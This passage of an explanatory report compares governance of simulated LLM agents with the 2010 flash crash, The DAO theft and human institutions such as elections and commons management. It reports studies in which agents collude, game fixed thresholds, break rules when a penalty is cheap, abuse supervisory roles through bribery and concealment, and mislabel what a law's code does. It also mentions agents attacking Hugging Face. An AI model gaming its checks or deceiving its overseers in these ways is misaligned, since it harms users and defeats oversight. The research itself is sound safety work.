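The score measures how the firms divide the products, not what buyers pay. In the earlier study that this experiment replicates, the price of a product starts at $100 and falls by $0.50 for each unit the firms make. A unit costs one firm $40 to make and the other $50. In the competitive benchmark, the cheaper producer makes about 47 units and the other about 27, which gives a price of about $63. If the cheaper producer were the only one making the product and maximised its profit, it would make 60 units and charge $70.

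But agents in the earlier study often settled on about 80 units and 5. This counts as severe collusion by the formulas above, yet at a price of $57.50, buyers pay less than in the competitive benchmark. A divided market may still hurt them later, if the dominant firm learns to restrict its output. The experiment shows that penalties can change how agents divide a market, but the main results don't include prices. Total profits were 16% lower under the graph than without governance, partly because of the fines.

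The Oracle also measured concentration and specialisation, the same features that determine the score. The agents therefore learned to avoid what the rule measured, which helps buyers only to the extent that those features reflect the harm to them.

### When words are enough and when a penalty backfires

*Learning to Behave* (Bojja and E, 2026) studied a different market, in which two Gemini 2.5 agents competed and one chose before the other. The authors compared five forms of governance and tracked predation, which in economics usually means accepting losses to drive out a rival. Even without governance, the predation rate stayed near 13%, which they attribute to the models' training.

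Both studies found that a written norm without enforcement did little. Bojja and E call such a norm "cheap talk", meaning a non-binding message that agents lose nothing by sending. Their evidence that enforcement works is weaker. A stated norm combined with penalties that applied only some of the time produced what they call "directional improvements", and the improved behaviour carried over to a new market. The rate of bad behaviour was also low to begin with, so there was less to correct.

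They also found that the agents settled early into a way of behaving and kept to it, so rules may need to be in place from the first round. In the market experiment, the first sanction took effect in about round 5 on average, but from the start the agents had received notices describing the monitoring and the penalties.

Messages can help agents cooperate without enforcement when the agents want the same outcome. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four agents play the Stag Hunt, a game in which everyone gains most if all cooperate but an agent that cooperates alone loses out. Exchanging one-word messages raised their cooperation from 0% to 48.3%. In that game, an agent mainly needs to know what the others will do. A colluding firm has to give up profit to stop colluding, and a message doesn't compensate it for that loss.

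Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for a penalty to deter. If Δ*π* is the extra profit per round from colluding, *p* is the probability that the evidence leads to a penalty, and *S* is the expected loss when it does, then deterrence requires

*pS* ≥ Δ*π*.

If collusion earns a firm an extra $300 a round and the firm has a 50% chance of a penalty, the penalty has to be at least $600 to offset one round's gain. If the firm can collude for five rounds before the penalty arrives, it gains $1,500, and the penalty has to be at least $3,000.

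The first tier of fines may also be too low for some markets. A firm fined 35% of its profit still gains from colluding if collusion raises its pre-fine profit by more than about 54%, and deterring it then requires the higher tiers.

Stating a penalty that is too small may be worse than stating none. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested twelve models as procurement chatbots that had to follow environmental regulations. Specifying a penalty could turn a legal duty into a cost-benefit calculation that favoured breaking the law. For example, if an inspection costs €10,000 and the stated fine for skipping it is €5,000, an agent that compares the two will skip the inspection, though it might have carried it out if it had known only that it was compulsory.

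The best form of enforcement can also depend on the model. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez had pairs of agents set prices under three kinds of oversight: logging their decisions, asking for one revision, or vetoing them. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level, and the revision request pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's prices below it. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above that level under all three. An operator who changes the model therefore has to test the rules again.

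### Who corrects the enforcers?

No firm could persuade or bribe the Oracle and the Controller, because both were ordinary programs. But such programs can only enforce what their designers can measure, and a firm may learn to stay just inside the limit. For example, a firm that sells 76% of a product while its rival sells 24% would pass the check, because the sum of their squared shares is about 0.64 and the limit is 0.65. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may game fixed thresholds.

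Favouritism and fraud are harder to define in a formula, so an organisation might let other agents judge them. Those agents could then abuse their own authority. Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, simulated governments in which each agent represented an institution, such as a treasury, a parliament or a court. They compared three structures:

- The centralised structure, labelled "communist", had 21 agents and concentrated power in a small executive and a planning authority.
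- The parliamentary structure, labelled "socialist", had 23 agents, including an elected parliament, a constitutional court and a national labour council.
- The federal structure had 28 agents and divided power among a president, a legislature, courts and independent agencies.

Vedanta and Kumaraguru stress that these are simplified templates and not models of real countries. When they removed the political labels in further runs with GPT-5 mini, the agents still broke the rules in broadly the same way.

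Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the transcripts in segments and rated each for abuse of power, private benefit, concealment and harm to institutions. A run counted as corrupt if at least one segment scored high enough and fell into one of eight categories, such as bribery, theft or favouritism. The table shows the share of corrupt runs, with severe cases in brackets. Each figure comes from 8 to 12 runs.

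| Model | Centralised | Parliamentary | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75% (50%) | 30% (10%) | 42% (17%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% (10%) | 0% (0%) | 60% (40%) |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 70% (60%) | 50% (30%) | 60% (50%) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 90% (70%) | 80% (80%) | 70% (70%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% (80%) | 80% (50%) | 100% (100%) |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure matters more than the model, except for models that fail almost everywhere. The table gives this only limited support. Without Qwen3.5-4B, which was corrupt in every run, the average ranges from 48% to 69% across structures and from 23% to 93% across models. Structure has the larger effect within some pairs of models, such as GPT-5 mini and Claude, but the worst structure is different for each of those two.

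The parliamentary structure did best or tied for best with every model except Qwen3.5-2B, but it isn't clear why, because the structures differed in their institutions, economies and number of agents as well as in how they divided power. With so few runs, Claude's 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%.

The judge's errors matter too. It agreed fairly well with people on 200 segments, and its misses somewhat outnumbered its false alarms, so Vedanta and Kumaraguru consider their rates slightly conservative. But a single flagged segment marks a whole run as corrupt, and runs averaged about 150 segments. If the judge wrongly flagged even one honest segment in 1,000, about 14% of honest runs would look corrupt.

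The study is good evidence that agents can abuse supervisory roles, and that formally separating powers may not prevent it. Claude had the lowest corruption rate of all the models overall, but was still corrupt in six of ten runs under the federal structure. Vedanta and Kumaraguru recommend testing such systems before giving them real authority, keeping logs that others can audit, and having people oversee high-impact decisions. They also write that light safeguards reduce the risk in some settings, but their table of safeguard tests lists the results as not reported.

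### Agents that write their own laws

The agents who live under the rules could also write them. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tried this with GovSim, the simulation in which Piatti and colleagues saw agents exhaust shared resources. The idea follows a principle from Elinor Ostrom's work on human commons, that people bound by a rule should help to change it.

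Five agents fish in one lake, which starts with 100 units of fish. After each round the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. If the agents catch 50 units a round, the other 50 grow back to 100, so the agents can keep fishing indefinitely. If they catch 60 units a round, the lake holds 80 at the start of the second round and 40 at the start of the third, when they empty it. Each agent needs 7 units a round. An agent that can't cover this from its catch or savings starves and leaves the game for good.

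After fishing, the agents discuss what to do, and each may propose one law as a short program. Laws can limit catches, set how much of an excess catch an offender loses, move resources between agents and a common treasury, or expel an agent. Software first tests each proposal on a copy of the game and rejects it if it finds an error, such as creating resources from nothing. The agent that proposed it can revise it up to twice. The agents then vote, and a law passes with a majority. It then runs automatically every round until they repeal or amend it.

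Rehm tested eight models in three versions of the lake, with five runs per model. A run succeeded if it lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved.

| Lake | Sustainable catch per round | Needed by five agents | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75% |
| No slack | falls to 32.5 | 35 | 5% | 5% |
| Fatal scarcity | falls to 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

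With abundant fish, the power to make laws raised the success rate by 22.5 percentage points, from 21 of 40 runs to 30. The evidence for this gain is not strong. The difference was statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.035), but not after Rehm corrected for six comparisons (*p* = 0.211). Results also varied widely by model, with Claude Haiku 4.5 rising from zero successes in five runs to four, and Mistral Small 4 falling from three to one.

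The gain disappeared when fish became scarce. Under fatal scarcity, only one of the 40 groups that could make laws succeeded, and it did so by expelling four of its five members, including the one who wrote the law. Rehm counts this as "intact-community survival" because nobody starved, though many people would also call the loss of four members a failure.

### Why the agents didn't save the fishery

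When the lake can sustain only 28 units a round, it can feed four agents but not five, so someone has to leave or starve unless the group has savings. Rehm found that agents often proposed expulsions but rarely approved them. Across all three lakes, 17% of proposed laws visibly expelled someone, and only 1.6% of those passed, compared with 35% of proposed catch limits.

Under fatal scarcity, agents proposed 118 laws whose previews named the agents they would expel. The named agents voted for these laws 6% of the time, compared with 18% for the agents who would have stayed. Of the 118 laws, 91 would have expelled two or more agents, although removing one early might have been enough.

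Rehm therefore identifies the vote as the main bottleneck. But when one agent could enact laws alone, only 15% of groups succeeded, even though every valid expulsion law took effect. The difference from the voting groups' success rate was not statistically significant. The single lawmaker also enacted slightly fewer laws than the voting groups.

Two other changes each raised the success rate under fatal scarcity to 27.5%. One let the models reason at greater length before they proposed and voted. They then passed many more laws, and all 11 successful groups had expelled someone. The other gave the group a treasury of 100 units, enough to cover the agents' eventual shortfall of 7 units a round for 14 rounds if they managed the lake well. Of the 11 groups that succeeded with a treasury, ten kept all five members. The agents had to pass a law to distribute the treasury before they could use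 it, and many groups failed even with enough resources.

Expulsion laws passed more easily when nobody had to leave immediately. Rehm took one law from an earlier run and changed only when it would take effect. Voters approved it on 8.3% of ballots when the preview named the agent who would leave at once, and on 54.7% when the expulsion would happen in a later crisis. Two thirds of the voters mentioned the removal when they explained their votes, so they had not simply missed the clause.

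The preview tested a law only against the present state of the lake, so it did not show an expulsion that depended on a future shortage. A useful safeguard would be to also run each proposed law against possible later states, including a nearly empty lake, and show voters the results. Rehm notes that this is possible when laws are written as code. When a preview did name the agent who would leave later, approval dropped to 32.6%.

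Voters also need a reliable account of what a law does. A comment in the law that expelled four agents described the selection as a "fair lottery", but the code chose agents by how long they had been active. Voters saw a one-sentence summary and a list of the agents it would expel, not the code.

Short additions to the instructions changed the votes even more. Under fatal scarcity, agents approved their own removal on 91% of ballots after a note about duty to the community, and on 2.5% after a note about acting in their own interest. Because one note can change the votes this much, they are weak evidence of what the agents would choose under other instructions. Whoever writes the instructions may have more influence over the laws than the agents who vote on them.

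### From simulated rules to deployed agents

These simulations are useful for comparing rules because researchers can run the same situation many times and change one thing. They can also reveal a flaw before it does harm, as Rehm's did with deferred expulsions. They are much less informative about how often, or for how long, agents will obey a rule in ordinary use.

One reason is that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set their firms' costs, so they could calculate how competitive firms should behave and choose thresholds to match. An online marketplace rarely knows its sellers' costs, so it might be unable to distinguish a seller that specialises because it makes one product cheaply from one that has divided the market with a rival.

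The simulated groups also had few members and short histories. Two firms remembered the last 30 rounds, and five agents fished for 12 rounds. Agents that run for months have more time to find loopholes, and new agents can join while others leave.

Penalties also have to matter to the agent or to its principal. A fine influenced the simulated firms because they were instructed to maximise profit. It would have meant little to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, since they were trying to pass a hacking test and had no profit to lose. Suspension works whatever the agent's goal is. When an agent works for a company, fining the company may work better than taking money from the agent's own accounts, since the company can change the agent's instructions, replace its model or switch it off.

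Finally, someone must have the authority to enforce the rules, and on open networks hardly anyone does. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) checked the network around OpenClaw, a system for running personal agents, against 64 functions that a society needs according to one sociological theory. He found at most 19% of them, mostly technical infrastructure, and almost no active governance. The count depends on the theory he chose and on publicly documented evidence. Penalties are also easy to evade if an owner can register a new agent in minutes, because a suspended agent can return under another name with a clean record. A penalty would then have to apply to the owner, and on an open network other participants may not know who that is.

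## How have people halted and reversed failures in automated markets and ledgers?

On an open network, where hardly anyone can enforce rules, it is also unclear who could undo what agents have done. People faced this problem in June 2016, when a thief took more than $50 million from an investment fund that ran as a program on a public ledger. In 2010, automated trading had helped to crash the US stock market, but there exchanges and regulators had the power to intervene. Neither case involved language models, but in both, programs reacted to one another faster than people could follow.

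### How selling fed on itself on 6 May 2010

On May 6, 2010, share prices in New York had been falling all day on news of the European debt crisis. Shortly after 2:30 p.m. they began to fall much faster. The market lost more than another 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated together and reported twice, first in May in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010).

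*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010) begins with the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Each minute, the program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly this made it sell.

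Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. They soon began to resell the contracts, largely to one another. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the fund's program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts around until volume reaches 30,000 in a minute, the program sells 2,700, even though no more investors want to keep the contracts. In one 14-second period before the low point, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

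The fall spread to shares because other firms trade on the gap between futures and share prices, buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. Many investors had also left stop-loss orders, which turn into orders to sell at any price once a share falls to a set level, so each fall could trigger more selling. Meanwhile, some of the firms that normally offer to buy shares stopped doing so. For certain shares, the only remaining offers to buy were stub quotes, which firms post at a cent or so to meet a formal duty and never expect anyone to accept. Shares in the consulting company Accenture, which had been trading near $40, sold for one cent at 2:47:54 p.m. and recovered within seconds.

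*Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report* (2010), from CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, played down the fund's role and put its orders at 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. That is a weak defence, because the crash took minutes and the fund accounted for about 9% of trading while its program ran. The preliminary report offers better evidence in the fund's favour. The fund and other traders had carried out hedges of similar size before, and the fund kept selling while prices recovered, so its order alone doesn't explain the crash. In 2015 the CFTC also accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of adding to the pressure with large sell orders that he meant to cancel.

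### What a five-second pause did

At 2:45:28 p.m. the futures exchange's software automatically stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The software checks whether the latest price would set off a series of stop-loss orders that would push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six points in either direction. If so, it pauses the market before those orders can execute.

According to CME Group's testimony on the crash, the price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second, on the sale of only 1,100 contracts. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell had widened from its usual quarter of a point to 6.5 points. Trading resumed at about 1,056.50, again with a quarter-point gap, and the price then rose more than 40 points.

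CME Group credits the pause with the recovery, because it gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. This is plausible, since a program that sells in response to the last minute's volume has no new volume to respond to while trading is stopped, and five seconds is a long time for the programs that might buy. But CME is judging its own safeguard, and nobody can test whether the market would have recovered that afternoon without it.

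The pause also covered only one market. More than two minutes after futures trading had resumed, Accenture's shares fell to one cent. An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is a basket of shares that investors trade like a single share. A Vanguard ETF that holds the whole US stock market sold for 15 cents at 2:55:32 p.m., when the general recovery was well under way.

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had its own safeguard, which slowed trading in a share after a sharp price move. Other exchanges kept trading the same shares at full speed. Some people told the regulators that this made matters worse because brokers sent orders to exchanges with fewer buyers. Others argued that the slower trading attracted buyers. The preliminary report leaves the question open. According to the report, though, nearly 83% of the securities with the most extreme prices did not trade on the NYSE, so its safeguard could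 not have affected them directly.

### Which trades the exchanges cancelled

Exchanges already had rules that let them cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, but that evening they had to decide what counted as erroneous when thousands of securities had moved at once. They and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, chose to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. They cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, 227 of which were ETFs. The shares involved were worth $212.4 million at their 2:40 prices.

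The threshold was well above the 10% to 20% that exchanges typically use for an ordinary mistake in one or a few securities. According to the regulators' table of ETF trades, investors made 8,054 trades between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices 20% to 60% below the 2:40 level, and all of them stood under the higher threshold.

Suppose an ETF was worth $50 at 2:40, which put the cut-off for cancelling trades at $20. An investor whose stop-loss order sold at $19 got the shares back, but one whose order sold at $21 a moment earlier did not, and lost $29 a share.

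Cancelling a trade could also hurt the buyer. A trading firm might have bought at $19 and resold at $45 a minute later, expecting to gain $26 a share. The exchange would cancel the purchase but let the sale stand, because $45 is only 10% below the 2:40 price. The firm would then have to deliver shares it didn't own. If it bought them at $50, it would lose $5 a share, even though it was one of the few willing to buy during the crash.

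A firm that expects its trades to be cancelled may stop buying when prices fall sharply, which deepens the fall. Traders told the CFTC and SEC that they had not known which trades would be cancelled. CME Group asked for uniform standards, set in advance, for cancelling trades, and the SEC began working with the exchanges on clearer standards.

### Preventing bad trades with price bands

In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial of circuit breakers that paused trading in a single stock after an extreme price move. Exchanges then replaced these with "limit up-limit down", which prevents trades outside a moving price band (SEC, *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment*, 2019). The SEC approved the new system on 31 May 2012 (SEC, *Investor Bulletin*).

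The *Limit Up/Down FAQ* from Cboe, another exchange company, explains that the band surrounds a reference price, which is the average price of eligible trades over the past five minutes. In an example from the LULD Plan's website, the reference price is $25.00 and the band runs from $23.75 to $26.25, or 5% either way. Nobody can trade the share below $23.75. If the cheapest offer to sell falls to exactly $23.75, the share enters a "limit state". If buyers accept all the offers at that price within 15 seconds, or sellers cancel them, trading continues. Otherwise, the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five minutes.

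With a 5% band around a reference price of $40, Accenture's shares could not have traded below $38, let alone at a cent. The band therefore removes most of the need to cancel trades afterwards, along with the unfairness of choosing a cut-off for cancellations when everyone knows who will gain.

A band that follows the price doesn't stop a slower decline. A share that falls steadily by 4% every five minutes stays within a 5% band but loses about 39% of its value in an hour.

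Market-wide halts are meant to deal with large falls at any speed. They apply when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close. The first two levels stop trading for 15 minutes, and the third stops it for the rest of the day. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2020), a law firm's note, reports that certain stock index futures use the same three levels and that options exchanges typically halt along with the stock market. Shared levels make it harder for selling to move from a halted market to one that is still open.

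On 6 May 2010 the S&P 500 fell to about 8.5% below its previous close. The rule for halting the whole market then required a 10% fall in another index, the Dow Jones, so it did not apply. The current rule would have halted the market at 7%.

### Can a halt bring on the fall it is meant to stop?

Traders who know the threshold for a trading halt can act before the market reaches it. Suppose a halt begins when the market is down 7%, it is already down 6.5%, and an investor needs to sell today. By waiting, the investor risks being unable to sell at all, so they sell now. If many others reason the same way, their orders push the market down to the 7% threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. In Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's 1994 model of it, traders who fear a halt trade earlier, which makes prices more volatile and the halt more likely.

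China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause after a 5% move and closure for the day after a 7% move. Both took effect on the first trading day. On 7 January the market closed after less than half an hour of trading, and the regulator suspended the system that night. Because the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, anyone still holding shares after the first pause had a strong reason to sell before the second halt. The episode is consistent with the magnet effect but doesn't prove it, because investors were also worried about the currency and the economy.

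Evidence of this kind is hard to interpret because halts happen only on days when prices are already falling sharply. Prices that kept falling after a halt might have fallen further without it, and prices that recovered might have done so anyway. The theory does suggest avoiding long halts and predictable triggers. Investors have less reason to rush to trade before a pause of five seconds or five minutes than before one that lasts until the next day. The E-mini's trigger was also harder to anticipate than a published percentage, since it depended on which stop-loss orders were waiting. Keeping thresholds secret, as Reid and colleagues recommend for agents, would have a similar effect.

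### How a thief emptied a third of The DAO

Ethereum is a public ledger, with identical copies kept on thousands of computers. It records who owns its currency, ether, and runs programs called smart contracts, which hold ether and pay it out according to their code. One of these, The DAO, was an investment fund whose members used ether to buy votes on what to finance. It raised more than $150 million in May 2016, according to Fortune (2016).

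A member who disagreed with the others could use a function called "split" to move their share into a new "child" fund. The program paid out the share before it reduced the member's recorded balance. On 17 June somebody exploited this with a program that called the function again before the first call had finished. If the recorded balance is 100 ether, the first call pays 100, and the second pays another 100 because the balance has not yet been reduced. Thirty calls in one transaction would pay 3,000 ether.

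People had known about this kind of flaw for days. CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016), published three days before the theft, described the problem as found and "reportedly fixed". WithSecure Labs (2016), a security research group, wrote that one of the fund's creators had publicly assured investors that the fund was not at risk. The thief took about 3.6 million ether, a third of the fund's holdings, within a few hours.

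The loss also affected ether holders who had never invested in The DAO. Exchanges stopped withdrawals of ether, and its price fell 29% within hours, from $21 to $15, as Finextra's *DAO hack sparks crypto currency panic* reported.

### A delay of 27 days

The thief could not spend the stolen ether at once because it was in a child fund, and The DAO's code blocked withdrawals from a new child fund for at least 27 more days. SiliconANGLE (2016) describes the waiting period as a precaution against rapid withdrawals. It applied to honest members too, and it worked without anyone having to notice the theft. But the code included no way to cancel the transfer during that time.

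Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's founder, proposed a first response the same day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (Buterin, 2016). It was a soft fork, a tightening of the ledger's rules. The miners, who ran the computers that added transactions to the ledger, would reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its child funds. He stressed that this involved "NO ROLLBACK". It would freeze both the thief's and the honest members' money while people discussed what to do next.

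A hard fork would go further, changing the ledger to move the ether from these funds back to investors. Every computer that wanted to stay on the new version would have to install new software. An online petition, *Hard fork Ethereum to revert the hack of The DAO*, suggested doing both, with the freeze on 23 June and the refund on 27 June. The third option was to do nothing and let the thief keep the money.

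The debate moved more slowly than the petitioners had hoped. Szilágyi wrote for the Ethereum Foundation on 24 June, in *DAO Wars* (2016), that many people wanted an immediate hard fork but nobody fully understood its implications yet. Miners were still deciding whether to support the soft fork that would freeze the funds when researchers found a flaw in it (Hacking Distributed, *Posts from June 2016*, 2016). A miner had to run a transaction to learn whether it touched the frozen funds, and if it did, had to discard it without charging the usual fee. An attacker could therefore flood the network with computationally demanding transactions for free. The developers abandoned the soft fork, which left a choice between the hard fork and doing nothing.

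### The vote and the split

Todd, in *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, objected to the pressure for a fork, including from Ethereum's own developers, and called for a vote weighted by ether holdings. In an informal vote of this kind in July, holders of about 87% of the participating ether supported the hard fork. But only about 5.5% of all ether was used to vote, so the votes in favour represented less than 5% of the currency.

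The low turnout is weak evidence for either side. Holders who didn't vote may have been content with either outcome, may not have heard of the vote in time, or may have kept their ether on exchanges, where they could not easily vote with it. The vote was also not binding, so each miner, exchange and user still had to choose which software to run.

Most of them chose the fork, which took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. The ether was still in the child fund. The new software moved the balances of The DAO and its child funds to a refund program, where investors could exchange DAO tokens for ether at a rate of 100 to one. All the other transactions since 17 June stayed in the ledger. In the terms used for agents' mistakes, the fork was a compensation rather than a return to a checkpoint, which would have erased a month of everyone else's payments.

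A minority refused and kept running the old software. Their ledger, in which the thief still had the ether, became Ethereum Classic. The two ledgers shared the same history up to 20 July, so anyone who owned ten ether before the fork now owned ten on each. For a while, some people lost money because a stranger could copy a payment made on one ledger and submit it on the other, where it was also valid.

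### Was it right to reverse what the code had allowed?

Fortune quotes an open letter whose unnamed writer claimed to be the attacker. The writer said they had studied the code, found a feature that rewarded splitting with extra ether, and "rightfully claimed" 3,641,694 ether. Nobody has shown that the letter was genuine, but some people who condemned the theft supported its argument. The DAO had advertised itself as a fund governed by code rather than by managers or courts. On this view, investors had accepted the code, including its mistakes, and could not appeal to an unwritten intention if they later disliked a result.

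Someone can share Todd's objection without siding with the attacker. The attack was on the DAO, one program running on Ethereum, and not on Ethereum itself. Changing the ledger to rescue one fund's investors meant that an influential enough group could change anyone's balance, and that other victims of faulty programs could ask why they didn't deserve the same help.

Supporters of the fork replied that no investor had meant to agree to this. They argued that "split" existed to let members leave with their own share, and that taking the same share repeatedly was theft, whatever the program permitted. They added that there were many victims, the money had not moved on, and a refund would harm hardly anyone except the thief. Buterin's advice to programmers on the day of the theft shows that he did not regard code as the only authority. He told them not to put more than about $10 million into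 a single program for the time being, unless its value rested on an agreement that people could change if a bug appeared.

The dispute is partly about whether people can make one exception without making the ledger unreliable in general. Later events suggest that they can at least refuse the next request. In November 2017, a flaw in wallets from the company Parity locked up more than 500,000 ether. The owners asked for another change to the ledger, and the community did not agree to one. Ethereum thereby avoided a second split, but the outcome also supported Todd's worry about unequal treatment, because the investors of 2016 got their money back and the wallet owners did not.

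One post on Hacking Distributed argued for giving smart contracts an escape hatch, a way to stop or amend a contract without changing the ledger. Everyone can read how the hatch works before they invest, but they then have to trust whoever controls it. The DAO had promised to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

### How the two responses compare

| | US stock market, 2010 | The DAO, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
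| Automatic pause | Five seconds, in futures only | None |
| Delay before effects became final | Three business days until shares and money changed hands | At least 27 days before the thief could withdraw |
| Who decided on reversal | Exchanges and FINRA, under an existing rule with a new threshold | Everyone who ran the ledger's software, with no rule |
| Time to decide | Hours | 33 days |
| Who lost by the decision | Sellers just inside the 60% limit, and some buyers whose trades the exchanges cancelled | The thief, on the new ledger, and opponents of the fork |

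A limit on withdrawals, like the pause in futures trading, would have helped The DAO. If the fund's code had allowed at most 1% of its ether to leave per hour, the thief would have needed more than 30 hours to take a third, and people could have responded while most of the ether was still there.

In both cases, the delay gave people time to reverse a transfer before its recipient could pass the proceeds on. A US share trade in 2010 took three business days to settle, so the exchanges could cancel it by changing their records. If thousands of sellers had already received and spent the cash, the exchanges would have had to recover it from each of them. The delay in The DAO was nine times as long, but its members used most of it to work out who was entitled to decide.

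The exchanges acted within hours because they already had undisputed authority to cancel trades. Their decision was not necessarily fairer than Ethereum's, since investors who disliked the 60% limit had no say in it. Ethereum's users argued for a month, but a ledger is easy to copy, so those who lost the argument could leave with a working ledger and all their ether. Sellers who had lost $29 a share could not start a second stock market in which the exchanges had cancelled their trades too.

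## How do human institutions correct their errors, and what carries over to agents?

Sellers who disliked the exchanges' decision in May 2010 couldn't move to another stock market or dismiss the people who made it. Citizens can't easily leave their country either, but in a democracy they can dismiss their government. The philosopher Karl Popper thought this power to dismiss a government mattered more than how citizens chose it.

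### Dismissing a government without violence

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper objected to the question of who should rule, which political thinkers had asked since Plato. *Who Should Decide?* (2010), an essay on his argument, explains that good and wise rulers are hard to find, so a state needs institutions that keep bad rulers from doing too much damage.

Popper (1988), in *The open society and its enemies revisited*, asks how people can in practice get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. His solution is a rule of law under which a majority can vote the government out. People who have lived with the results of a government's policies are at least somewhat qualified to judge it, even if they could not have designed better ones, though Popper doesn't claim that the majority is usually right. No majority, however large, may abolish this procedure. Popper therefore avoids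 a problem with the view that the people have a right to rule, which is that they might use that right to install a dictator.

The procedure also has to remove someone in practice, which is why Popper opposed proportional representation. Suppose a governing party falls from 52% of the seats to 46%, and a small party wins 6%. Although voters have just turned against the governing party, it can stay in office by forming a coalition with the small party.

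Governments can be removed peacefully, but this has been far from the norm. The political scientist Adam Przeworski counted 544 changes of power through elections and 577 through coups between 1788 and 2008. His count doesn't show that governments voters can remove also govern better.

Project Syndicate's *Democracy Without Democrats* raises another weakness in Popper's test. Voters may replace people who believe in democracy with people who don't, and then there may be no next election. Kuypers, in a newsletter essay, adds that a peaceful correction can still be slow, wasteful or poorly informed.

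### Exposure by the press

Voters can dismiss a government for a failure only if they know about it. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen claimed that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy. He argued that a free press reports hunger early and elections give rulers a reason to act on the reports. Famines kill the poor and hardly ever the people in government, so a ruler who faces no elections or criticism may lose nothing by ignoring one. Prevention is also affordable, because a famine seldom affects more than a tenth of the population and the state can pay those people to work so that they can buy food.

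During China's famine of 1958 to 1961, local officials competed to report large harvests and no newspaper contradicted them. By Sen's account, the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. Tens of millions of people died. When drought struck the Indian state of Maharashtra in 1973, the authorities created about five million temporary jobs and prevented a famine.

Critics such as Olivier Rubin point to deadly food crises under elected governments, including those in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Defenders of the claim that democracies prevent famines can reply that these were not full famines, or that the democracies were not functioning well. Each reply is reasonable, but both narrow the claim, which makes it weaker than it first sounds.

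Sen himself raised a more damaging objection. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze estimated that India had about 3.9 million more deaths a year than it would have had at China's ordinary death rates. Over eight years, that is roughly the death toll of the Chinese famine. Newspapers covered droughts well, but they did not treat ordinary undernourishment as news. The same difficulty arises when a group of agents changes what it means by "resolved" over several weeks, because there is nothing to report on any single day.

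### Monitoring and small penalties in a shared resource

Elections and newspapers put pressure on rulers from below. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that police themselves. For *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems, each shared by 50 to 15,000 people, and looked for what the lasting ones had in common.

Elinor Ostrom identified eight design principles for managing shared resources. The resource and its users have clear boundaries, the rules fit local conditions, and the people bound by the rules can help change them. Monitors are users or answer to the users. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences. Members can settle disputes cheaply, outside authorities respect their right to organise, and large systems consist of layers of smaller ones.

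With good rules, monitoring can take almost no extra effort or money. In Alanya, Turkey, fishers draw lots for their starting sites and move along by one site each day, so everyone gets a turn at the best ones. If someone takes a good site out of turn, the fisher whose turn it is will be there that morning to notice. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who fined people for grazing too many cows kept half of each fine.

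Ostrom thought small first penalties work because most people will obey a rule as long as they believe others do. A farmer who takes extra water once, in a bad drought, may need only a reminder that someone is watching, and a heavy fine might turn them against the system.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 studies to see whether groups that followed the principles tended to succeed and groups that didn't tended to fail. They found the principles well supported. They also split three of them in two. For instance, they separated monitoring users from monitoring the resource's condition.

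Most of this evidence compares groups after the fact, so it can't easily show whether a fishery stays healthy because its members watch one another or whether a healthy fishery gives them the means to do so. Laboratory experiments by Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner (1992) help separate cause from effect. Players who drew on a shared resource without talking earned 21% of the possible gain. Players who could talk repeatedly earned 73%, and those who talked and chose their own system of fines earned about 90% after paying for them. But each group had eight players, and Cox and colleagues discuss critics who doubt that principles from small communities hold for large ones, or who say the principles neglect outside markets and unequal power.

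### How an air-accident board separates causes from blame

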